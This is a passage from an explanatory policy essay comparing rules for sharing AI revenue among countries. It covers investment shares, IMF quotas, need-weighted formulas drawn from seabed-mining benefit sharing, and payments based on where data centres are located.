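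MacAskill does not make clear whether the founders would also share in the 10%. In his summary, he lists this equity among the benefits for non-members. But under the draft treaty, member countries receive their investment profits in addition to what non-members in good standing receive, which suggests that the founders would get both. Leaving out the nine founders would raise the payment to the country of 10 million by about 6%, to $339 million, and India's by about 10%, to $10.0 billion.

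Which states count as being in good standing matters more. Forethought's draft lets the members decide this by a two-thirds vote but does not specify what happens to an excluded state's equity. If the remaining states divided it, excluding China would raise India's payment to about $10.9 billion. Founders that also drew on the 10% would then gain from every exclusion they voted for.

The split itself may not be secure either. Amending the treaty also takes two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by equity, but companies that buy equity cannot vote. If only the members' equity counts, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes (78%) before any other state bought a stake, enough to amend the treaty alone. MacAskill's summary adds the safeguard that two-thirds of the founders must agree, but the treaty text omits it. He also does not specify how the eight other founders would divide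 their 15%.

### Shares for anyone who buys them

If investors can buy shares in AI companies, no treaty needs to fix percentages. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and sell shares to governments, investment funds and individuals worldwide. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom suggests a possible limit for each country, perhaps as high as 20%, and says that some classes of share could carry far more votes than others. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model.

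Under this model, a country's share of the revenue depends on how much stock in the AI companies its government and residents have bought. Returns go to the shareholders, so a government that bought no stock receives only what it can raise in tax from the companies or from shareholders who live in its territory.

Bostrom argues that dividing revenues by share ownership would be less unequal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.89 for the world's wealth and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. For an American project he gets 0.96, even if every American benefits equally. When one group divides everything equally and nobody else gets anything, the coefficient is one minus the group's share of the population, and Americans are 4.2% of the world's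 people.

The comparison is fair but limited, because a scheme can easily be more equal than a project that gives 96% of humanity nothing. Equal shares per person would have a coefficient of 0. Bostrom would reply that nobody with the power to set up such a scheme has a reason to do so. He concedes that people in lower-income countries would have very little influence under his own model, and asks "compared to what?" Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

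States would first need the money to buy shares. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at its listing price, so 1% of the company would have cost about $11 billion. That is more than half the annual national income of a country of 10 million people with an average income of $2,000. The share price also includes the profits that investors already expect, so a government that buys at the market price gains if profits exceed expectations and loses if they fall short. Most of the wealth from the expected profits goes to the founders and early backers. Buying shares may still be sensible for a country that fears AI will damage its other sources of income, since the shares would probably do well in that case.

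The model also depends on property rights that some governments do not respect. The LessWrong page *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* gives the example of China, which limits foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies. It reports Bostrom's reply that the model is meant to be feasible in the near term and should be judged against alternatives such as an American government project or doing nothing.

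### Economic size and the IMF

A formula can also base a state's share on its national output, whether or not the state has invested anything. The share then depends on how output is measured. By Bostrom's figures, the United States has 26% of world output at market exchange rates, but about 15% after adjusting for price differences.

The argument from risk does not support dividing revenues by economic size, because a state with a large economy has risked nothing if it has not invested. Economic size is a reasonable stand-in for investment where states contribute according to the size of their economies. It would also suit a fund that replaced income lost to AI, since the same number of lost jobs means more lost income in a country with high wages. Neither reason applies to a dividend that firms finance and states only receive.

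The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has the best-known formula of this kind. Each member has a quota, which determines what it pays in, most of its voting power and how much it can normally borrow. The current formula dates from 2008 and makes quotas proportional to

(0.50 Yᵢ + 0.30 Oᵢ + 0.15 Vᵢ + 0.05 Rᵢ)^0.95

where every letter stands for country i's share of a world total.

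- Y is output, with a weight of 60% on the figure at market exchange rates and 40% on the figure adjusted for prices.
- O is openness, the sum of the country's current payments to and receipts from abroad.
- V is how much its foreign receipts and capital flows vary.
- R is its official reserves.

The exponent narrows the gaps slightly. A country whose weighted score is 100 times another's gets a quota about 79 times as large.

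The IMF's quota formula only guides negotiations. China's actual quota is about 6.4%, roughly half what the formula would give it, while the American quota of about 17.4% is larger than the formula would give. Changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change. In December 2023 the IMF's governors agreed to raise every quota by half, which leaves the shares unchanged. Intelsat's permanent treaty avoided this problem by recalculating shares every year without a vote.

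In August 2021 the IMF used these quotas to divide something close to a windfall: special drawing rights worth about $650 billion, the largest allocation in its history. A special drawing right is a reserve asset that a government can exchange for dollars, euros or another major currency. A government pays interest for as long as it holds fewer than it received, so an allocation is more like a cheap and permanent line of credit than a grant.

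Rich countries received about $375 billion, or 58% of the total. Emerging and developing countries received about $275 billion, of which only about $21 billion went to low-income countries. The United States got about $113 billion, or $340 per American, and India got about $18 billion, or less than $13 per Indian. If the IMF had divided the same sum equally among the world's people, India would have received about $115 billion.

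Most rich countries had little use for the extra reserves, and the G20 group of large economies set a goal of passing on $100 billion to poorer countries. The IMF announced in 2023 that pledges had reached this figure. Countries provided the money as loans rather than gifts because their central banks wanted claims that they could still count as safe reserves, and because European law restricts what central banks may finance. Much of it went to two IMF trusts, one that makes cheap loans to low-income countries and a newer one that lends for up to 20 years for purposes such as adapting to climate change. In 2024 the IMF also allowed its members to use up to about $20 billion to buy a form of capital issued by development banks, which can then lend several times as much.

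The original allocation took effect on a single day, but redirecting even part of it took years, and the poorer countries received that part as loans. An unequal division of AI revenue would probably be similarly hard to correct afterwards.

### Existing inequality and the reserved slice

Critics object that these rules reproduce existing inequality. Division by economic size leaves the ratios between countries' incomes unchanged, because every country's income rises by the same percentage. The two hypothetical states, one with 90 million people on $2,000 each and the other with 10 million on $50,000, have national incomes of $180 billion and $500 billion. Dividing $68 billion between them by economic size adds 10% to both, or $200 per person in the poorer state and $5,000 in the richer one. The ratio between their incomes per person stays at 25 to one, and the gap grows from $48,000 to $52,800.

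Dividing revenues by investment could also widen the ratio. A government that struggles to pay for schools cannot set aside the same fraction of national income for an AI project as a rich one. The rich government can also reinvest its returns when the project sells more equity to finance its next system.

Defenders can reply that a reserved share, like the 10% in Forethought's draft, corrects some of this and still leaves investors with most of the profit. MacAskill thinks the share would also make the project safer, because states that benefit from the project have less reason to steal its models or build dangerous rivals. The cost to investors is small. If they require a 10% return and keep nine-tenths of the profit, the project has to earn 11.1%. Few projects that promise to transform the world economy would earn more than 10% but less than 11.1%.

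But the same arithmetic suggests that the share of profit given away could be much larger. The developer in the earlier example, with a $250 billion profit and a $100 billion normal return, could give away 60% of its profit and still pay investors that return. Allowing for the risk of failure would lower this figure, perhaps by a lot, but the incentive argument gives no reason to choose 10%, which reflects a judgement about what the United States would accept.

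MacAskill's draft divides the slice without regard to income, and half of it without regard to population. If $1 trillion were distributed, the slice would give Norway about $52 per person and Ethiopia about $8. Dividing the whole slice by population would nearly double India's payment, to $17.7 billion, and cut the payment to a country of 10 million people to $122 million. A slice meant to reduce inequality would have to go mainly to poor countries. If the IMF had reserved 10% of its 2021 allocation for low-income countries, they would have received $65 billion, three times what they got, and rich governments would not have needed to lend them the money later.

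Intelsat's order of payments suggests another way to set the size of other states' share. The developer could pay its investors a rate agreed in advance, including an allowance for risk, and divide whatever remained under a different rule. Other states' share would be nothing in a poor year and could be well over half in a very good one. The rate would be difficult to choose. Intelsat's board could look up the cost of money in world markets and add a margin for the risk of a fairly well-understood kind of satellite. Nobody knows the chance that a given AI project will succeed, and if the agreed rate is too low, investors will stay away and there will be no revenue to divide.

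## Larger shares for poorer countries

A need rule gives a poorer country more money per person than a richer one, because an extra dollar does more good for someone who has little. A family living on $2,000 a year might spend an extra $100 on medicine or school fees, while a family living on $50,000 might hardly notice it.

A formula needs a number for how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to a person with income y is proportional to 1/y^η, where η is called the progressivity parameter. When η is 0, a dollar has the same value for everyone. When η is 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to a person with a tenth of the income, and when η is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

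Reliable figures for individual incomes are scarce, so the usual version treats everyone in a country as having its average income. The measure is GNI per person, which is gross national income divided by population. If Gᵢ is this figure for state i, and G is the average for all participating states, then each resident of state i has a weight of (G / Gᵢ)^η. The state receives

Aᵢ = P × Nᵢ(G / Gᵢ)^η / [N₁(G / G₁)^η + N₂(G / G₂)^η + … + Nₙ(G / Gₙ)^η]

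The average G appears in every term and cancels out, so only relative incomes matter. If every country's income per person grew by 3%, no share would change.

The table gives the shares of two countries with equal populations, one of them ten times richer per person.

| η | Value of a dollar in the poorer country, relative to the richer | Poorer country's share | Richer country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
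| 0 | the same | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 100 times | 99.0% | 1.0% |

With η at 0, the rule gives equal shares per person. With η at 1, the two hypothetical states from earlier sections (90 million people on $2,000 each and 10 million on $50,000) would receive 99.6% and 0.4% of the revenue. If the total were $68 billion, each person would get about $752 in the poorer state and $30 in the richer one. Dividing the same sum by economic size gave $200 and $5,000.

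### Why richer countries still receive something

The need rule does not maximise total welfare, even on its own assumptions. Take three countries of 50 million people each, with average incomes of $1,000, $2,000 and $20,000, and $80 billion to divide. Total welfare would be highest if the first $50 billion went to the poorest country, raising its average income to $2,000, and the two poorer countries then split the other $30 billion equally, reaching $2,300 each. Under this approach, the richest country would get nothing until both of the others had reached $20,000, which would take $1.85 trillion.

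This result holds for any η above zero. A dollar does the most good when it goes to the poorest person, whether it is worth twice as much to them as to someone richer or a hundred times as much.

With η at 1, the need rule would instead give the three countries about $51.6 billion, $25.8 billion and $2.6 billion. It divides money in proportion to the value of an extra dollar in each country, whereas a welfare maximiser would start with the country where that value is highest. The loss in welfare can be fairly small. In the two-country example, the first dollars do 92% as much good under the need rule as they would if they all went to the poorer country, compared with 55% under equal shares. With three countries, the need rule's figure falls to 81% because some of the money goes to a country that is poor but not the poorest.

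The need rule gives even the richer country a share, so every state has some reason to take part. For a similar reason, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund may have to guarantee every country some money. If the fund reserved 18% of its money for equal shares per person and gave the rest to the poorer of the two countries in the table, the richer one would get 9%, almost exactly its share under the need rule with η at 1. A guarantee could therefore produce much the same division without an exponent, at least when there are only two countries.

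### The legal duty to share seabed royalties

Deep-sea mining negotiators have come closest to writing a rule for dividing a worldwide windfall by need. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, where deposits contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 2022 its members were 167 states and the European Union. The United States is not a member because it has not ratified the underlying treaty (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

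That treaty, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, makes these minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 140, mining must benefit humanity as a whole, wherever states are located, with particular consideration for the interests and needs of developing countries and of peoples who have not achieved self-government. The International Seabed Authority must share the financial benefits equitably and without discrimination. The Authority's policy brief *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) draws two reasons for sharing from this article. Humanity's shared ownership supports equal shares, and the special regard for developing countries supports larger shares for the poor.

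The Authority would make two deductions from mining companies' royalties before sharing them. It would first cover its own running costs, which its members now pay. It would then put money into an Economic Assistance Fund for developing countries that mine the same metals on land and lose export earnings because of seabed production. An Economic Planning Commission is supposed to set the criteria for this help, but the Authority's Council failed to adopt a draft decision to create the commission. Until it does, nobody can know how much would be left to share.

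The negotiators who wrote the convention left the formula for later. When the Authority's Finance Committee took up the question in 2018, almost the only earlier work was a 1971 United Nations report. The committee's consultant, the economist Dale Squires, and Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General, led the writing of most of the resulting study. That study, the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (Technical Study 31, 2021), compares three formulas.

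- The original formula multiplies a state's share of the population by its income weight, (G / Gᵢ)^η, and then scales the results to add up to one. This is the need rule given above.
- A second version adds a floor and a ceiling, meaning a smallest and a largest share that any state can receive.
- The geometric-mean formula takes the square root of the original score before scaling.

In symbols, the third formula gives each state a score of

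√[Pᵢ × (G / Gᵢ)^η]

where Pᵢ is the state's share of the population of all member states. Squires and Lodge concluded that any of the three would be acceptable but that this one had the best results for equality and global welfare.

### How the geometric mean changes the shares

The table shows some of the shares in the 2022 brief, with η at 1.

| Country | Share of population | GNI per person | Original formula | Geometric mean |
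|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| Pakistan | 3.19% | $1,535 | 5.38% | 3.18% |
| Bangladesh | 2.45% | $1,613 | 3.93% | 2.72% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.25% | $500 | about 6.5% (recalculated) | 3.50% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The brief gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo 0.10% under the original formula, which must be a misprint. The country's population and income imply about 6.5%, and the same calculation closely reproduces the brief's figures for the other large countries.

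Taking the square root reduces the effect of both income and population. A country with a tenth of another's income and the same population gets about three times as much money instead of ten times. A country with 100 times the population and the same income gets only ten times as much. Reducing the effect of income makes the formula less generous to poor countries, and reducing the effect of population makes it much less generous to people in large countries.

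Suppose the Authority had $1 billion to share. Under the original formula, India would receive about 19 cents per person and Tuvalu about 7 cents, which makes sense because Tuvaluans are almost three times as rich. Under the geometric mean, India would receive about 5 cents per person and Tuvalu about $12.50, roughly 250 times as much, even though the formula is meant to help poorer people.

The geometric mean did well because of how the International Seabed Authority measured equality. The brief's main evidence is a Lorenz curve, a graph that ranks states from the smallest share to the largest and shows how far the division is from perfect equality. India and Tuvalu each count once, so a formula scores better the closer it brings their totals together, and equal shares per state would score perfectly. That may be a sensible aim for an organisation of states, but it differs from helping the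 poor and does not justify choosing the geometric mean for AI revenue.

The square root also rewards countries for splitting up, though less than equal shares per state would. If a small country divided into two halves with the same average income, the halves would together receive about 41% more than the original country did.

According to the brief, population affected a state's share several orders of magnitude more than the income weight did in a regression. The difference is probably due to units. Population shares range from almost zero to about 0.2, while Somalia's income weight may exceed 100, so one-unit changes in the two are not comparable. In the formula, when η is 1, doubling a country's population has the same effect on its score as halving its income per person. Somalia, with about a hundredth of China's population, would receive nearly as much as China.

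The brief also reports that more member states would lose than gain if η were raised to 2. Squaring the income weight greatly favors the few poorest countries. Under the original formula with η at 2, Somalia would get more than three times as much as India, which has over 90 times as many people. A large sum would then depend on whether Somalia's average income is really $107, so a high η seems unwise even for states that care a great deal about poverty.

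### Estimating η from United Nations dues

Squires and Lodge estimated η from how United Nations members split the cost of the UN's regular budget, rather than pick a value arbitrarily. Each member's share is based on its national income, with a discount for poorer countries. If states agreed to this scale because they thought it fair, it may reflect how much more they believe a dollar is worth to a poor country than to a rich one.

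The method assumes equal absolute sacrifice, meaning that dues should cost people in every country the same amount of welfare. Let a be the fraction of income per person that goes on dues, and m the fraction of an extra dollar of income that would go on dues. If the value of a dollar is proportional to 1/y^η, equal sacrifice implies

η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

United Nations dues are a tiny fraction of income, so η is almost exactly m divided by a. If a country pays 0.003% of its income in dues (a) and would pay 0.0033% of an extra dollar (m), η is 1.1. If dues are proportional to income, m equals a and η is 1.

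The International Seabed Authority examined assessments from 2001 to 2018 and used an η of 1 in its main calculations for mining royalties. It used 1.1 for low-income landlocked countries when dividing the separate payments that coastal states would owe for exploiting the outer continental shelf. The convention gives the least developed and landlocked countries special priority in sharing those payments.

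This is a reasonable way to find a number that states may accept, but it is weak evidence about the value of money. An η of 1 means little more than that dues are roughly proportional to income. Governments also bargained over the scale, including a ceiling of 22% on the largest contributor's share. And a government might accept a discount for poor countries when the bill is small but oppose the same principle when dividing hundreds of billions of dollars. For AI revenue, states would have to choose η openly as a political decision, with United Nations dues as a precedent for starting at about 1.

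### The 2025 revision

Squires returned to the problem in a report to the Finance Committee in April 2025. As Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, describe the new formula, it multiplies three indicators and takes the cube root:

(Pᵢ × Vᵢ × ωᵢ)^(1/3)

- P is again the state's share of the population.
- V is its score on the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, a measure of how exposed a country is to shocks outside its control.
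- ω is a weight for unequal opportunity.

The calculation of ω uses a statistical model that predicts each country's income from circumstances its government cannot change, so that countries are compensated for bad luck but not for bad policy. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data.

The weight appears to be inverted. It equals predicted income divided by the world average, so a country whose circumstances predict a high income gets a larger share. In the calculations by Bombaka and Tippet, Algeria receives 1.2% of the money and Uganda 0.7%, although their populations are similar and Algeria is several times richer. Dividing the world average by predicted income would probably give Uganda a larger share than Algeria, as a formula that accounts for unequal opportunity presumably should.

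The cube root further weakens the effect of population. A country with 1,000 times as many people as another would receive only ten times as much if the two were otherwise equal.

### How much money each state would receive

Bombaka and Tippet's study, published in February 2026, recommends a moratorium on deep-sea mining. Greenpeace, which opposes such mining, commissioned it. The study assumes that six mines would open in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone of the Pacific, three in 2028 and three in 2031. The companies would pay a royalty of 2% of the value of the metals for five years and 6% after that. The Authority would keep $13 million a year for administration and set aside a quarter of its royalties to compensate countries that mine on land. Bombaka and Tippet divided the rest using the 2025 formula.

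The amounts below are per year, in 2018 dollars.

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metals sold | $5.55 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.05 billion |
| Royalties paid to the Authority | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Left for member states | $70 million | $365 million | $709 million |
| Average African state | $340,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
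| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |

Zambia would receive $281,000 a year at first, or about 0.001% of its national output. The Marshall Islands would receive $11,000, while its government collects about $31 million a year from tuna fishing fees.

These figures are not forecasts, since no commercial mine exists and Bombaka and Tippet treat six as a fairly favourable case for testing the system. They also note that the companies would keep 94% to 98% of the revenue, though this is before the cost of building and running the mines. Their totals leave out any money for the Enterprise, the Authority's planned mining arm, which would have an earlier claim than member states. Mistakes in the formula would shift money between countries but could not make the sums large, because even in the best years an equal split would give each person about ten cents.

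Bombaka and Tippet conclude that no formula can redistribute much when there is so little to share, and their figures support this. The amount is small because of the royalty and the size of the industry, so their conclusion does not count against a need rule. Zambia's share is about 0.4%. A single firm with AI profits of $5.4 trillion would owe $851 billion under the Windfall Clause, and 0.4% of that is $3.4 billion, or roughly a sixth of Zambia's national output by the study's figures.

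### Spending the money on shared projects

When there is little money, a common fund for projects is an obvious alternative to payments to states. The United Nations report of 1971 warned that early payments to every government might be too small to matter, and suggested concentrating the money on programmes such as development in the poorest countries. Technical Study 31 proposed a Seabed Sustainability Fund, which could pay for deep-sea research, conservation and training. It could also save part of its income for future generations and smooth out changes in metal prices.

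Most delegations that spoke in December 2021 liked the idea of a fund for marine science. Some wanted it to pay for global public goods more broadly, such as limiting climate change and eradicating infectious diseases. By 2024 the proposal had become the Common Heritage Fund, with draft financial regulations, a management board, a scientific committee and an audit body.

The Finance Committee has kept working on both the fund and direct payments. According to Bombaka and Tippet, none of its proposals up to 2025 guarantees any state a minimum payment, and governments would receive money only after the Authority had met its other obligations. They urged member states to consider halting the proposals at the Authority's meetings in March 2026, so the members had not settled on a system when the study came out, about eight years after the committee began.

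Bombaka and Tippet object that research and training would become the main benefit only because there was no money for anything else. They accept that such benefits are legitimate under the convention but doubt that they can replace payments. Their doubt seems justified for deep-sea research, because countries with research ships, universities and mining companies can use the results most, even if in theory everyone can use them. Vaccines or cheap crops would be better for poor countries, but states would then argue over which projects to fund instead of over a formula.

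An AI windfall fund would probably begin in a similar position. A firm with a $200 billion profit would owe $800 million under the Windfall Clause, close to what the seabed might yield in a good year. Shared projects would make sense at that stage. Once payments reached hundreds of billions of dollars, each state's share would no longer be too small to matter, so an agreement could set a threshold in advance for switching to direct payments.

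### Poor people in middle-income countries

National average income does not show differences within a country. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria are middle-income countries, but hundreds of millions of poor people live in them. A need rule based on average income gives these people less money than equally poor people in countries with lower averages.

Suppose two countries, each with 100 million people, have $10 billion to divide between them. The first has an average income of $1,500 and 60 million people in poverty. The second has an average income of $7,500 and 20 million people in poverty. If η is 1, the first receives $8.3 billion, or $139 for each poor person, and the second receives $1.7 billion, or $83 for each. If η is 2, the amounts per poor person are $160 and $19. A higher η should reflect more concern for the poor, but here it leaves much less for each poor person in the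 second country.

The Global Resources Dividend, which the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed in the 1990s, would avoid this problem by concentrating on poor people wherever they live. Governments would keep control of their natural resources but pay into a fund a small part of the value of any they used or sold. Pogge suggested raising around $300 billion a year, then about 1% of world output, and spending it so that everyone could meet their basic needs with dignity. Steiner's Global Fund, by contrast, would pay rich and poor people the same amount.

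Pogge did not provide a formula for sharing the dividend among states. The simplest formula that fits his purpose scores each state by the number of its people below a poverty line. The second country in the example would then receive 25% of the money instead of 17%, and both countries would receive $125 per poor person. But this formula counts someone just below the line the same as someone who is starving, and stops counting people once they rise a dollar above it.

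A need rule can avoid the line by adding up the value of a dollar to each resident instead of calculating it from the national average income. Suppose half of a country's people have $2,000 each and the other half have $18,000. The average is $10,000, and with η at 1, a dollar is worth 1/10,000 to a person with that income. Averaged over all residents, it is worth about 1/3,600, so the country's score would be 2.8 times as high. This method fits the reasoning behind the rule better than using national averages does. But it requires good household surveys, and a government could raise its score by letting inequality grow. The extra money helps the poor only if the government passes it on.

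### Losing money by growing

Under a need rule, a country's share falls if it grows faster than the others. With η at 1, a small country whose income per person rises by 1% loses about 1% of its payment, and with η at 2 it loses about 2%. Critics may say this penalizes success.

For the country as a whole, the penalty is usually small compared with the growth. If the payment is worth 2% of national income and η is 1, each extra dollar the country earns reduces its AI payment by 2 cents. If the payment is worth a sixth of national income, as in Zambia's case, an extra dollar reduces it by about 17 cents. Growth would leave the country poorer only if the payment were larger than its national income.

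Growth could still leave a government's treasury worse off. If the government collects 15% of national income in taxes, an extra dollar of income brings in 15 cents of tax but reduces its AI payment by 17 cents, for a net loss of 2 cents. With η at 2, the net loss would be about 19 cents. The objection is therefore weak for small payments but serious for large payments to governments, particularly those that collect little tax.

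Defenders can reply that payments ought to fall as need falls, because the money can do more good elsewhere. They can also soften the effect by using average income over the previous ten years, which would give a growing country time to replace the lost payments with taxes. A lower η would reduce the loss directly, but the poorest countries would receive less. Pogge wanted his dividend's rules to reward governments that reduced poverty effectively, so that a country that succeeded would gain some money as well as lose some.

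Squires's use of predicted income offers a more complete answer, provided that countries with lower predicted incomes get larger shares. Better schools or less corruption would raise a country's actual income but barely change the circumstances used to predict it, so its share would hardly move. The drawback is that people in countries that are poor because of bad government would receive less than equally poor people in countries that are poor because of geography. Few people under bad governments chose them, and they need the money just as much.

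## Shares by where the computers stand or the customers are

A hosting rule ignores how many people a country has and how poor they are, and pays for machines instead. If Cᵢ is the AI computing capacity on the territory of state i, the state receives

Aᵢ = P × Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

Supporters of dividing revenue by where the computers stand argue that AI cannot run without the land, electricity and water that hosts supply, and that hosts put up with the consequences. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, according to its Central Statistics Office. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes how operators, who once spread their sites out to be near users, now build AI data centres in dense clusters, so much of the new demand falls on a few regional grids. The neighbours get few jobs in return. In Virginia,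 the largest data-centre market in the United States, a typical large building has a staff of about 50, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors. A growing number of American localities are approving bans on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

A host government can also switch the machines off or seize them. Forethought's draft treaty would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, in case the American government tried to take over the data centres on its territory. A host might reasonably ask for something in return for accepting such limits on its control.

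But operators already pay hosts for much of what they use, by buying land and electricity and paying local taxes. Those taxes supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the Virginia communities that the auditors examined. The hosting rule is most convincing for burdens that operators don't pay for, such as grid upgrades that raise every household's bill. Those burdens have little to do with AI profits. If the shared revenue doubled, a host's payment would double too, although its data centre would make no more noise and use no more water.

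### Computing capacity by country

The hosting rule needs a measure of capacity, and several are available. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the electrical power of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* adds up the performance of clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts data centres of every kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by owner, regardless of location.

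| What is counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of AI data centres, by location | 2024 | United States 67% (9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts) |
| Performance of GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% |
| Data centres of all kinds, by location | 2026 report | United States 5,427, more than ten times any other country |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner | end of 2025 | Chinese companies just over 5% |

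The United States has the largest share on every measure of location. It has about 4% of the world's people but 67% of the computing capacity, so a formula based on capacity would give it $67 billion of every $100 billion shared.

China's position is much less stable. It ranks second in cluster performance, but a 2025 count of buildings by the data-centre directory Cloudscene put it behind Germany and Britain. Germany has only a marginal role in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI, so dividing revenues by number of buildings would mostly reward countries for ordinary data centres that store files and run websites. China's share by ownership is about a third of its share by location, but the two estimates have different dates and cover different sets of chips, so the true gap may be smaller.

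Shares can also differ depending on whether the formula measures computers' power use or their performance. Older chips use more electricity for the same calculation, so a formula based on megawatts would reward states for using inefficient chips. Performance is a better measure of useful capacity, but inspectors would have to know which chips are in each building. Customs records could help, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database, updated in November 2026, that uses imports and domestic production to estimate where AI chips are.

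Many countries host data centres that foreign companies own. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment. For AI projects, the figures were 27% and 56%. Domestic operators accounted for only 19% of the AI investment. Another quarter of that investment had no identified operator, so the American and domestic shares may both be too low. A hosting rule based on location would pay the countries where these AI data centres stand, while one based on ownership would send most of the money to the United States.

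Payments could stay concentrated even as AI capacity grows. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* estimates that capacity could reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030 if companies carry out their disclosed plans. Three countries would have 81% of it, and the ten largest hosts would have 93%. More than 180 other UN members would share the rest, and many would receive nothing.

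### Location in Nigeria and the Timor Sea

Oil-producing regions have long argued that they should keep part of the revenue from their territory. This idea, known as the derivation principle, is part of Nigeria's 1999 constitution. Section 162 requires that at least 13% of the revenue the federation receives directly from natural resources go to the states it came from. The federal, state and local governments then share the rest. An AI treaty with the same rule would set aside 13% of the pot for hosts and divide the other 87% by another formula. The United States, with 67% of capacity, would receive about 8.7% of the pot for hosting.

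The share of resource revenue that Nigeria gives to the producing areas has changed with political power. The constitution at independence in 1960 gave the regions 50% of mining royalties and rents. Military governments later reduced the producing areas' share to 3% or less. By then, most of the money came from oil in the Niger Delta, the home of relatively small ethnic groups. At a national conference in 2005, delegates from the delta demanded at least 25%, rejected an offer of 17% and walked out. The main hosts of AI are among the most powerful states, so they would probably start with a higher demand and be harder to refuse.

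Nigeria also had to settle where a state's territory ends. In 2002 its Supreme Court held that coastal states had no claim to derivation money from offshore oil, because their territory ended at the low-water mark. A 2004 law gave them a claim to derivation money from oil in waters up to 200 metres deep. An AI treaty could face a similar dispute if a data centre stood in one country and drew its electricity from a dam in another.

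Australia and Timor-Leste made the opposite adjustment for hosting. Their 2018 treaty covers Greater Sunrise, a gas field in the sea between them that had not produced any gas by 2026. Timor-Leste will receive 80% of the upstream revenue (the governments' revenue from extracting the gas) if a pipeline takes the gas to a processing plant in Australia, and 70% if the pipeline goes to Timor-Leste. With upstream revenue of $30 billion, processing the gas at home would cost Timor-Leste $3 billion. Each country's share is lower if it hosts the plant, because hosting brings jobs, tax and perhaps a new industry. Timor-Leste's government has nonetheless pressed for the plant to be on its own coast, so it presumably thinks hosting is worth more than ten percentage points of upstream revenue.

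Greater Sunrise seems a better comparison for AI than Nigeria. Nigeria's oil comes from under the land of the producing states, and spills have ruined farms and fishing grounds there. A data centre is more like a gas plant, because its owners choose a site and bring in most of what it needs. Under a Greater Sunrise rule, a host entitled to 10% of the shared revenue on other grounds would get somewhat less, since hosting already gives it investment, tax revenue and some control over the machines.

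Most American states offer data centres exemptions from sales tax. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment by companies using its exemption would not have come to the state without it, though this figure is rough because it depends on a judgement about what the companies would have done. Governments do not usually give up revenue to attract things they regard as a burden, so the exemptions suggest that they see hosting as a net gain. The local bans do not contradict this, because a country can gain from a data centre while the people beside it lose. Their losses may call for compensation from the operator or their own government, but they do not justify paying a national treasury a share of the world's AI profits.

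### Rewarding what can move

A company can respond to a revenue-sharing formula by building its next data centre elsewhere, whereas oil deposits stay where they are. The American states have seen the effects of formulas based on things that companies can move for decades.

A company that operates in several states has one national profit, and each state taxes a portion of it. Most states once calculated this portion by giving equal weight to property, payroll and sales:

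state's portion = (share of property + share of payroll + share of sales) / 3

Suppose a company makes a $900 million profit and has 4% of its property, 5% of its payroll and 3% of its sales in one state. The state averages these three percentages and taxes 4% of the profit, or $36 million. The company then builds a large data centre there, which raises the state's share of its property to 40%. Its taxable profit in the state rises to $144 million, although its sales there have not changed. If the state counted only sales, the taxable profit would be $27 million before and after.

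Each state therefore had a reason to reduce the weights on property and payroll. Iowa already counted only sales, and the US Supreme Court upheld its formula in 1978. Other states first doubled the weight on sales, and many later dropped property and payroll entirely. More than thirty states now use sales alone.

Economists disagree about how much investment this attracted. Using data from 1978 to 1994, Austan Goolsbee and Edward Maydew found in *Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing* (2000) that reducing the payroll weight from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment in the average state by about 1.1%. Other states lost jobs as a result, and the net national effect was close to zero. Kimberly Clausing studied a longer period in *The U.S. State Experience under Formulary Apportionment* (2016) and found little sign that jobs or investment responded to the formulas. The states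 may therefore have given up revenue for very little. Neither study covers data centres, which could respond more strongly than factories because they need few workers and a training run can take place far from any customer. But data centres are also more limited by access to power, which a change in the tax formula cannot quickly provide.

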